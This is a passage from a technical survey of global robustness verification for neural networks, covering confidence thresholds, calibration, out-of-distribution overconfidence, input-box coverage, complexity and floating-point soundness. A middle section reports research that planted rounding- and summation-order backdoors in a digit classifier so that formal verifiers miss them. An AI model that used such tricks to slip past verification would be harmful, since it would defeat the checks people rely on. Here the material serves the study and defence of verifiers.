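One argument for a full proof is that attackers choose their inputs. The certificate from Blohm and colleagues partly accounts for this. If the distance measurements are sound, an input counts as unstable when any change within ε alters its class, however unlikely that change is. The method in *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* is weaker because it draws both the input and the change at random. But even the stronger guarantee requires the original input to come from the distribution. With a limit of 1%, a million confident predictions may include almost 10,000 unstable ones, and an attacker who can choose the original input will look for those.

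Unlike a full proof of the asymmetric rule, the statistical certificate does not protect a user who sees only the altered input. In the earlier example, an attacker alters a photograph so that the network's answer changes from "cat" with 60% confidence to "dog" with 95%. At κ = 0.9, the original does not count as a violation because the network is unsure about it. The altered photograph does, but a random sample of ordinary photographs would almost never contain it. A network could therefore have a confident wrong answer next to every photograph it is unsure about and still get a certificate. The bound for mismatched distributions does not help, because an attacker who alters every image can change the distribution almost completely.

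The objection is weaker when no attacker chooses the inputs. Sensor drift and noise are not aimed at a network's weak points, and a sample that includes realistic faults can show how often those faults matter. For such a system, a certificate that allows 1% of confident answers to be unstable is more useful than a global verifier that times out.

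## Whether high confidence is a sound condition to build on

The sampling certificates of Blohm and colleagues hold only if enough inputs reach the confidence threshold κ, but the full proofs have no such requirement. If a network's confidence never exceeds κ in the domain, no pair of inputs can violate the asymmetric or the symmetric rule, so the network satisfies both at every tolerance ε. For example, a network that always gives its n classes equal logits has a confidence of 1/n everywhere. It satisfies both rules for every κ from 1/n upwards, but proving this is useless because the network doesn't distinguish between the classes.

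### Lowering confidence without changing an answer

A developer can get the same result with a useful network by dividing every logit by a constant greater than 1, which lowers the network's confidence without changing any prediction.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit lead of ln 9. After the developer halves the logits, an input needs an original lead of 2 · ln 9, or ln 81, to reach 0.9. A lead of ln 81 means odds of 81 to 1, so the rule at κ = 0.9 now covers only inputs whose original confidence was above 81/82, or about 0.988.

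The one-dimensional classifier with logits 100x and 0 violates both rules at ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.9, because it assigns 0.05 and −0.05 to different classes with 99.3% confidence each. The table shows the effect of dividing its logits by larger and larger numbers, for inputs from −3 to 3.

| Logits divided by | Highest confidence | Share of the domain above 90% | Both rules at κ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
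| 1 | almost 100% | 99.3% | violated |
| 10 | almost 100% | 92.7% | hold |
| 100 | 95.3% | 26.8% | hold |
| 200 | 81.8% | 0% | hold vacuously |

All four versions give the same answer to every input, and an attacker can change the same answers in each. Dividing by 10 is arguably an improvement, since a reading above 90% now indicates a stable answer. Dividing by 200 leaves no answers for the rule to protect. Knowing the threshold alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so anyone publishing a proof should also report what share of realistic inputs exceeds κ.

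### Looking for one confident input

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk of vacuous guarantees in their 2026 paper. TwoSafe does not search for a confident input, but it checks the centres of the zonotopes it processes, which takes little compute. Setting every generator to zero gives a concrete input, and running the network on it shows whether the network's confidence exceeds κ. This check found confident inputs for the law school, particle and activity networks, but none for ACAS Xu.

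There are reasons to suspect that the ACAS Xu guarantees are vacuous, though that failure doesn't prove it. The symmetric proof at κ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits, each creating two new zonotopes. If the check covered all of them, it tested over 300,000 points in a five-dimensional box without finding one with confidence above 60%. If no input in the box exceeds 60%, the proofs at 0.7 and 0.99 are vacuous too.

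ACAS Xu is also an odd choice for a confidence-based rule. Its designers trained it to estimate the cost of each of five actions, not the probability that an action is right. If they had expressed the costs in units ten times as large, every logit would be a tenth of its size and the network's confidence would be lower, but its advice would be the same.

An ordinary verifier could probably check whether the guarantees are vacuous, because the check involves only one copy of the network. By the margin formula, if an input has confidence above 60%, its top logit must lead every other logit by at least 0.405. If the verifier proved that no input in the box has such a lead, the guarantees would be vacuous. With five classes, finding an input with a lead of more than 1.792 would show that they are not. For an input with a lead between these two values, one could compute the softmax to see whether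 its confidence exceeds 60%.

Even a successful check finds only one confident input, possibly one that no sensor would produce. Counting the test examples whose confidence exceeds κ takes little extra work and is more informative.

### Two classes and a threshold of one half

A very low threshold creates the opposite problem. With two classes and κ = 1/2, the asymmetric rule exempts only exact ties, so it is almost the same as unconditional global robustness. On a connected domain, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can pass.

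When the threshold κ is slightly above one half, the tolerance ε matters a great deal. At κ = 0.51, the rule exempts inputs with a lead of up to 0.04. A network that uses both classes can pass if its lead changes by no more than 0.04 within ε of a boundary. For ε = 0.001, that allows a slope of 40 per unit of input, which many ordinary networks might satisfy. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 per unit. If inputs run from −1 to 1 and the slope stays below 0.4 throughout, confidence cannot exceed 69% on any input. A proof at a low threshold and a large tolerance therefore suggests that the classifier is either nearly constant or never very confident.

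Categorical inputs are an exception. Two different categories are a distance of 1 apart, so the property never compares them when the tolerance is below 1, and the domain splits into separate pieces. A network that approves loans for homeowners and refuses everyone else gives a constant answer within each piece, so it passes at κ = 1/2 while using both classes.

The Adult and Law School networks from the 2024 experiments may predict the same class for all or nearly all inputs, since they passed at every threshold above 0.5 and are about as accurate as always predicting the more common class. But their accuracy is weak evidence of this, because the German Credit network predicts both classes and still scored 71% on a dataset in which 70% of applicants are good risks.

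TwoSafe's later result for Law School is also compatible with a classifier that predicts both classes. It covers κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1 on a continuous box, where the exempt lead is 0.405 and the permitted slope near a boundary is about 4. Because the box is continuous, the result can be explained by a fairly gentle slope but not by categorical gaps.

### What calibration measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort test predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

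Suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 94%. The other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points, and the maximum calibration error is 10 points.

Athavale and colleagues answer the vacuity objection by appealing to calibration. They argue that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, and so already undesirable, and that reducing calibration error is a separate field of research. This reply works against the crudest way of satisfying the property vacuously. If the classifier in the last row of the earlier table is right about every input, its confidence is still at most 81.8%, so its calibration error is at least 18 points.

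The two tasks can also be kept largely separate in practice. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the logits by a constant that the developer picks using held-out examples. TwoSafe's proofs still apply after this step because they are about leads. A proof at κ = 0.99 covers leads of at least 4.595. If the developer then halves the logits, that minimum becomes 2.298, and the same proof holds at κ = 0.909. Retraining the network to improve its calibration would require a new proof.

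But calibration can't establish that confidence is trustworthy at every point in a domain, because it is measured by averaging over examples. Suppose a network's answer changes and changes back within an interval 0.001 wide, with 99% confidence each time. If no test example falls in that interval, neither calibration measure changes, but the network violates both rules there for any ε of 0.001 or more. The maximum calibration error doesn't help, because it is still computed from averages over the examples in the worst bin.

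Good calibration does not make a network useful either. A program that labels everyone in the Adult dataset as earning $50,000 or less, with 76% confidence, is almost perfectly calibrated, because the label is correct for about 76% of people in the dataset. It also satisfies every robustness rule, including the unconditional one.

Calibration and robustness can conflict. Suppose a bank approves every applicant who earns at least $50,000, and a network has learned this policy perfectly. A calibrated network should be close to 100% confident about someone who earns $49,999, because it is always right. But the asymmetric rule requires its confidence to be at most κ for everyone within ε of the boundary. If 5% of applicants are that close and κ = 0.9, this adds at least half a percentage point to the calibration error.

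The conflict disappears if ε reflects a real measurement error. When reported incomes can be off by $100, a person who reports $49,999 could be on either side of the line, so a calibrated network should have low confidence. Confidence should therefore be low at a boundary when inputs are noisy, but not in every task with a sharp dividing line.

### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network's confidence is least trustworthy on inputs unlike any training example. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

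The toy network becomes more confident as its input is scaled up. Its confidence in class A is 66.5% at the input (2, 1), 88.0% when both numbers are doubled, 99.3% when they are multiplied by 5, and 99.995% when they are multiplied by 10. This happens because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula on each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance. The theorem needs only the weak condition that no two classes have identical slopes in such a region.

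Temperature scaling only moves the effect to larger inputs. If the developer halves the toy network's logits, the confidence reaches 99.3% at (20, 10) instead of (10, 5). Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since large enough inputs of this kind pass any threshold below 100%.

Although the theorem requires an unbounded domain and the global rules usually cover a box, the problem also appears inside boxes. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the permitted range. Across four ordinary networks, confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

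The confidence-based rules can still hold when a network is confident far from its data. The toy network becomes more confident because the input moves further from the decision boundary, while the slope of its logits stays the same. An answer far from the data can therefore be confident and stable but meaningless. Such inputs also weaken the vacuity check, because noise may be the only input that reaches the confidence threshold.

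A radial basis function network behaves differently. Its scores depend on closeness to stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that it gives every class nearly the same probability far from those examples. For ReLU networks, they proposed training on noise images and penalising the highest confidence that an attack can find near each one. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the average confidence on attacked noise from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes, and test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. But average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, stayed at 76.4%.

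### Proving that confidence stays low

An attack may miss the worst case, so later work sought proven limits on confidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trains a network to minimise an upper bound on its confidence around unrelated images. The resulting digit classifier separated digits from letters well, although its training data contained no letters. The method reduced accuracy because the bounds were tight only for shallow networks.

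Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided most of this cost by using two networks. One is an ordinary classifier. The other, called a discriminator, estimates the probability d that an input belongs to the task at all. With K classes, the combined probability of a class is

d · p + (1 − d)/K

where p is the classifier's own probability for that class. If d is near zero, every class gets a probability near 1/K. Since p is at most 1, the combined confidence can't exceed 1/K + d · (1 − 1/K), whatever the classifier does. If a proof shows that d stays below 0.1 for every small change to an unrelated image, a ten-class system has a confidence of at most 19% there.

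Only the discriminator needs a proof, so the classifier can have any architecture. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs it receives are never negative. As those outputs grow with distance from the data, they can only lower the discriminator's output d, which counteracts the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described.

With this design, a proof of either confidence-based rule for the classifier alone would also hold for the combined system, because the combined confidence is never higher than the classifier's own and the ranking of the classes stays the same as long as d is above zero. At κ = 0.9 with ten classes, the rule would cover only inputs for which d is at least 0.89, which should exclude much of the noise.

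Meinke and colleagues prove low confidence only around particular unrelated images. A global version would have to define everything that does not belong to the task, which would again require the missing definition of a cat. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. It also gives a detector that works when a fixed minimum distance separates the two groups, but it is hard to check whether photographs have such a gap.

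More recent methods look at how confidence responds to small changes in the input. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds an "uncertain" answer to randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The method guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius produces a confident prediction of another class. When the researchers showed a CIFAR-10 classifier 200 pictures of telephones and keyboards, which are not among its classes, it returned "uncertain" more often than it did for familiar images.

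Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that small changes to an input lower confidence more easily when the input is unfamiliar. Their method searches near each input for the lowest confidence it can find and treats a low result as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The method detects such inputs well but provides no proof.

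### Stable answers can be wrong

The global rules never refer to the true class, so a network can satisfy them even when its confident, stable answers are wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every cat as a dog can still meet a robustness requirement, with or without a condition on confidence.

Stability and correctness tend to go together on ordinary data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) certifies an image if its margin exceeds a limit on how much a perturbation can change the gap between two logits. The researchers estimate this limit from a separate set of examples. In one comparison, certified images were correct 98.9% of the time, against 82.6%. Such a certificate is a useful filter, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

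The filter also became much less useful on corrupted images. With a limit estimated from clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the method certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean ones in the same runs. None of the certified corrupted images changed class, so the certificate held, but it covered very few images.

### Relying on a trusted reference

Teuber and colleagues have a stronger reply for confidence-based equivalence, since the confidence comes from a reference network that engineers already trust. Like Athavale and colleagues, they regard training better-calibrated networks as a separate line of research.

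This arrangement prevents a developer from weakening the property by rescaling the new network's logits. Dividing them by 2, or by 200, changes neither the network's predictions nor the set of inputs that the property covers. To weaken the property, the developer would have to alter the reference network or raise κ, which a reviewer could easily spot. The property can still be vacuous if the reference network's confidence never reaches κ, so a user should check how many realistic inputs reach that threshold.

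Trust in the reference network is limited because it usually comes from testing and operating the network on familiar inputs. Nobody has evidence that the reference's confidence means anything on the unrealistic inputs in the particle-physics boxes. This matters less for deciding whether a pruned network can replace its original than for robustness, because the replacement is meant to preserve the original's behaviour, including its mistakes.

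## Whether the proofs cover the whole domain and the running network

A verifier proves a global rule over a box of inputs that its user chooses. The boxes in Athavale and colleagues' TwoSafe experiments include one that covers about one part in 5,000 of a network's operating range and another that consists almost entirely of inputs no sensor would produce. The proofs also assume that networks calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round their results.

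### What the boxes contain

The activity recogniser, HAR, has the largest box. Each of its 561 inputs can take any value from −1 to 1, independently of the others. Most of these inputs are statistics computed from a phone's motion sensors, such as the highest value, lowest value and standard deviation of the acceleration over a few seconds. The box therefore includes impossible combinations, such as the largest standard deviation with highest and lowest values that are almost equal. Realistic inputs fill very little of the box. Even if the inputs were independent and each stayed within the middle 90% of its range, they would fill less than one part in 10^25 of it.

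When the input box includes unrealistic inputs, a proof over it is stronger but a refutation is less informative. TwoSafe's HAR proofs cover every real activity as well as the unrealistic inputs. But TwoSafe refuted the symmetric rule at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6 with a single pair of inputs, and the paper doesn't say whether anyone carrying a phone could produce them. If nobody could, the network may still be stable in use.

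Users could remove some impossible inputs by adding constraints, for example that the lowest acceleration can't exceed the highest. TwoSafe's linear programs could probably accept these, because both inputs are linear expressions in variables that the programs already contain.

The ACAS Xu box is too small. Both angles cover their full range, but the other three inputs do not. Converting the box back to physical units with the benchmark's standard scaling gives these ranges:

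| Input | Range in the box | Full range | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,948 to 60,760 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet | 7.9% |
| Aircraft's own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | 5% |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 5% |

Multiplying the shares shows that the proofs cover 0.02% of the operating range. This is the region in the rule about distant, slow intruders that Albarghouthi describes. Even flying straight at each other at the highest speeds in this region, the two aircraft would take at least 44 seconds to meet. The proofs do not cover closer encounters, where a sudden change of advice would be more dangerous. They also cover only one network, while the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45. The tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about 60 feet of distance, a third of a degree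 of angle and one foot per second of speed.

For the particle classifier, LHC, each of the 16 scaled inputs ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. This box may also be too small if the unit is one standard deviation, as in the boxes that Teuber and colleagues used for similar networks. Only about 38% of values from a bell curve lie within half a standard deviation of the average, so if the 16 measurements were independent, about one particle jet in five million would fall inside the box. Real measurements are related, so the true share is probably higher, but many jets must still lie outside.

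A paper that reports a global proof should therefore give the box in physical units and the share of realistic inputs that fall inside it. This share is easy to get by counting the test examples inside the box.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Larger boxes would make these proofs more meaningful, but verification is already difficult on the boxes researchers use. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding a violation in a single ReLU network is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

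The proofs work by translating logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a and b can each be true or false, and we want to satisfy four conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

This puzzle has no solution. It can be turned into a network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 − a represents "not a". The two terms of each condition must add up to more than 0.5, and |a − 0.5| and |b − 0.5| must both exceed 0.4, which keeps each input close to 0 or 1. Without the second requirement, a = b = 0.5 would satisfy all four conditions.

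Let v be the smallest margin by which an input meets these requirements, negative if any requirement fails. A small ReLU network can compute v, and some input makes v positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The translation also works for puzzles with three terms per condition, which are NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly.

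Teuber and colleagues extended this to Top-1 equivalence, where two networks must always predict the same class. In a simplified version, the first network always gives classes A and B the logits 0 and −1, so it predicts A, while the second gives them the logits 0 and v. The two networks disagree on some input exactly when v can be positive, so finding a disagreement is as hard as solving the puzzle. A tie at v = 0 does not count as a disagreement, so they first had to show that the original problem stays hard when every requirement is a strict inequality.

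Finding a disagreement is thus NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, the corresponding term for proving that an NP problem has no solution. For confidence-based equivalence, Teuber and colleagues prove only that finding a violation is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because their argument that it is no harder does not cover softmax.

The same construction shows that both confidence-based robustness rules are hard to check. Take one network with logits 0 and 50v, and let ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.9. If the puzzle has no solution, v is never positive, so the network always predicts A and satisfies both rules. If there is a solution, v is 0.1 there and falls through zero as one variable moves towards 0.5. The points where v is 0.05 and −0.05 are 0.1 apart, and the network puts them in different classes with 92.4% confidence each, which violates both rules.

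These results concern the worst case, so they don't tell us how long a particular network will take.

### Two copies and many splits

For a network with 300 ReLUs, the second copy of the network raises the number of possible on/off combinations from 2^300 to 2^600. How many ReLUs can be either on or off depends on how much the inputs vary.

Fukuda and colleagues tested two copies of a 1,034-neuron digit classifier. When they let an eighth of the pixels vary, an average of 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs were undecided. When they let all the pixels vary, the average rose to 406, and the number of problems that their tool SABRE solved fell from 41 to 24 out of 45.

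A verifier can prove that more ReLUs are always active or always inactive by splitting the input box into pieces, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 65,536 for the 16 inputs of LHC, and about 10^169 for the 561 inputs of HAR. Verifiers therefore split only where splitting is expected to help.

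Even so, TwoSafe's symmetric proof for ACAS Xu needed about 60 times as many splits at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 0.99, because the lower threshold applies the rule to more inputs and leaves less room for error in the bounds. The 168,798 splits at κ = 0.6, divided evenly among the five primary generators, would halve each one only three or four times. Splitting LHC's 16 primary generators as finely would produce more than 10^16 pieces.

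### Network size and training

TwoSafe's largest network has 500 ReLUs. A fully connected network with HAR's inputs, ReLUs and outputs has at most about 284,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters among the competition's regular benchmarks, and the VGG-16 network has 138 million. Verifiers attempt these larger networks but often don't reach an answer.

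The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the competition's image-generating networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and each query confines those inputs to small ranges. A large network can be easier to verify over such a region than a small network over its whole domain if most of the large network's ReLUs are either always active or always inactive within the region.

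The competition now has two benchmarks, monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu, that are available only in the query language that can describe several runs or networks. Each has 50 queries with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Judging by their names, they probably compare runs or networks. The networks are again small, since an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters.

The figure of 500 ReLUs also depends on how the HAR network was trained, since TwoSafe timed out on some queries about the LHC network, which has only 80 ReLUs. HAR was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

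The same sum of absolute weights limits how widely a neuron can vary. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has 561 weights of size 0.1. With inputs between −1 and 1, its weighted sum can range from −56.1 to 56.1, and a change of 0.001 in every input can move it by 0.056. If training leaves only 20 of those weights, the weighted sum stays between −2 and 2, and the same change moves it by at most 0.002. Adding a constant of 3 would then keep the neuron always on, so the verifier could treat it as linear without approximation error.

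This probably explains why TwoSafe proved every HAR result without splitting. Designers who want a global proof can therefore prepare for it during training, though the paper does not report how much the penalty reduced accuracy on HAR.

### Networks that change when deployed

So far, we have assumed that the networks calculate exactly. Computers usually run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216. If the computer then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, while a 64-bit calculation gives the correct answer, 1.

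The order of additions also affects the result. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones and the number 2^53, then subtracts 2^53. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding the ones first gives 512. If the computer starts with 2^53, rounding discards each added 1 and the result is 0.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers do not account for this second problem. Careful verifiers allow for rounding by rounding their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but only for the order in which they themselves add the numbers. In the example, a verifier that adds the ones first never needs to round and gets exactly 512. This is correct for the mathematical network, but a deployed network may return 0.

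A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every result the deployed network can produce. If a computer may add numbers in any order, some choice of numbers and order provably gives a result outside the interval bounds. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result, and finding that result is suspected to be NP-hard.

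To show that an attacker could exploit the problem, they hid backdoors in an image classifier for handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a neuron like the one in the example, which detects how the computer calculates. One type of backdoor responds to precision and three respond to the order of additions. Depending on what the neuron detects, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or its accuracy falls to 0.11%. The researchers tested the three order-based types in eight environments, combining two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images.

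| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the 32-bit or 64-bit one it targeted | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the network with the first of the order backdoors failed on nearly every image when it classified them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten. Verifiers caught this backdoor because their usual order of additions happened to give bounds that included the bad result. The third order backdoor is the example above, and all ten configurations missed it. None of the eight environments triggered it, so the threat is less immediate, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still find it because users rarely know every order their system may use.

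The experiments did not include TwoSafe, but its guarantee has the same limitation. Athavale and colleagues checked its central lemmas in Isabelle for real numbers, not floating-point ones.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

An attacker designed the backdoored networks to fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how often rounding invalidates guarantees for networks without backdoors. The certifier in the study checks whether an image's margin is larger than any change that the network's slope allows within ε. Its developers formally verified it, and its arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact too.

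Murray first searched for any false guarantee and, for each of three image classifiers, quickly found 30 pairs of inputs that the certifier guaranteed would share a class but that the 32-bit network classified differently. The tolerances were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. He then searched around the certified test images at the usual tolerances, from 0.141 to 0.3 in straight-line distance, and found no false guarantees. Most images had far more margin than they needed, and the rounding errors were very small.

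Murray changed this by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, so the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network remained 98.33% accurate, but for 24 of the approved images Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false guarantees.

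*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) is more pessimistic and describes rounding differences as large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. The two accounts are compatible because Murray's certifier overestimates how much the outputs can change, which leaves room for rounding. A more precise verifier can prove a property that only just holds, and even a small rounding error can then break it.

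Confidence-based rules are less vulnerable to rounding error than unconditional ones, because ordinary rounding changes the predicted class only when the top two logits are almost equal. The symmetric rule applies only when both inputs have a top logit well above the rest, but the asymmetric rule requires this only of the first input, so its neighbour could be close enough to a tie for rounding to change its class.

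### Verifying the network that runs

One remedy is to verify the program instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes studies that write the network as software, usually in C, so that a verifier can follow each operation. ONNX, the standard exchange format for networks, does not record enough detail for this. Following the program's exact order of operations also addresses the objection from Szász and colleagues, who note that interval bounds are practically sound if the order, precision and rounding rules are fixed and the verifier uses the same ones.

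*TAO* (2025) notes that fixing the order with libraries that make a network's results reproducible slows the network down and takes considerable engineering work. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

The competition's rules also address rounding, but mainly in counterexamples. The organisers used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof. These rules make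 disputes reproducible, but they don't show that a proof holds for other software.

Murray instead keeps the proof about the exact network and adds a limit on how far rounding can move its outputs. A slope limit can't account for rounding errors, since rounding may change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His certifier therefore requires a margin large enough to cover the effects of both the input change and the rounding. It rejected every guarantee that his counterexamples had refuted, and took milliseconds per image. It certified almost as many correctly classified images as before, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding in advance recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that implements it is unverified.

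The same idea could extend the confidence-based rules to deployed networks. Let D be the most that rounding can change the lead of one class over another, anywhere in the box. An input whose computed lead is at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) has an exact lead of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) − D. For the asymmetric rule, the verifier would have to prove that every neighbour of such an input keeps an exact lead of more than D. If D is 0.001 and κ is 0.9, the proof would have to cover inputs with an exact lead of at least 2.196 instead of 2.197, and show that their neighbours keep a lead above 0.001 instead of above zero. TwoSafe could do this by changing two constants in its linear programs.

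Someone would still have to calculate D for the whole box, whereas Murray's method calculates it around one input at a time. TwoSafe would also need protection from its own rounding errors, because Gurobi, which solves its linear programs, uses floating-point arithmetic too. In tests by Szász and colleagues, an older attack that exploits numerical errors inside such solvers succeeded against three of the verifiers.
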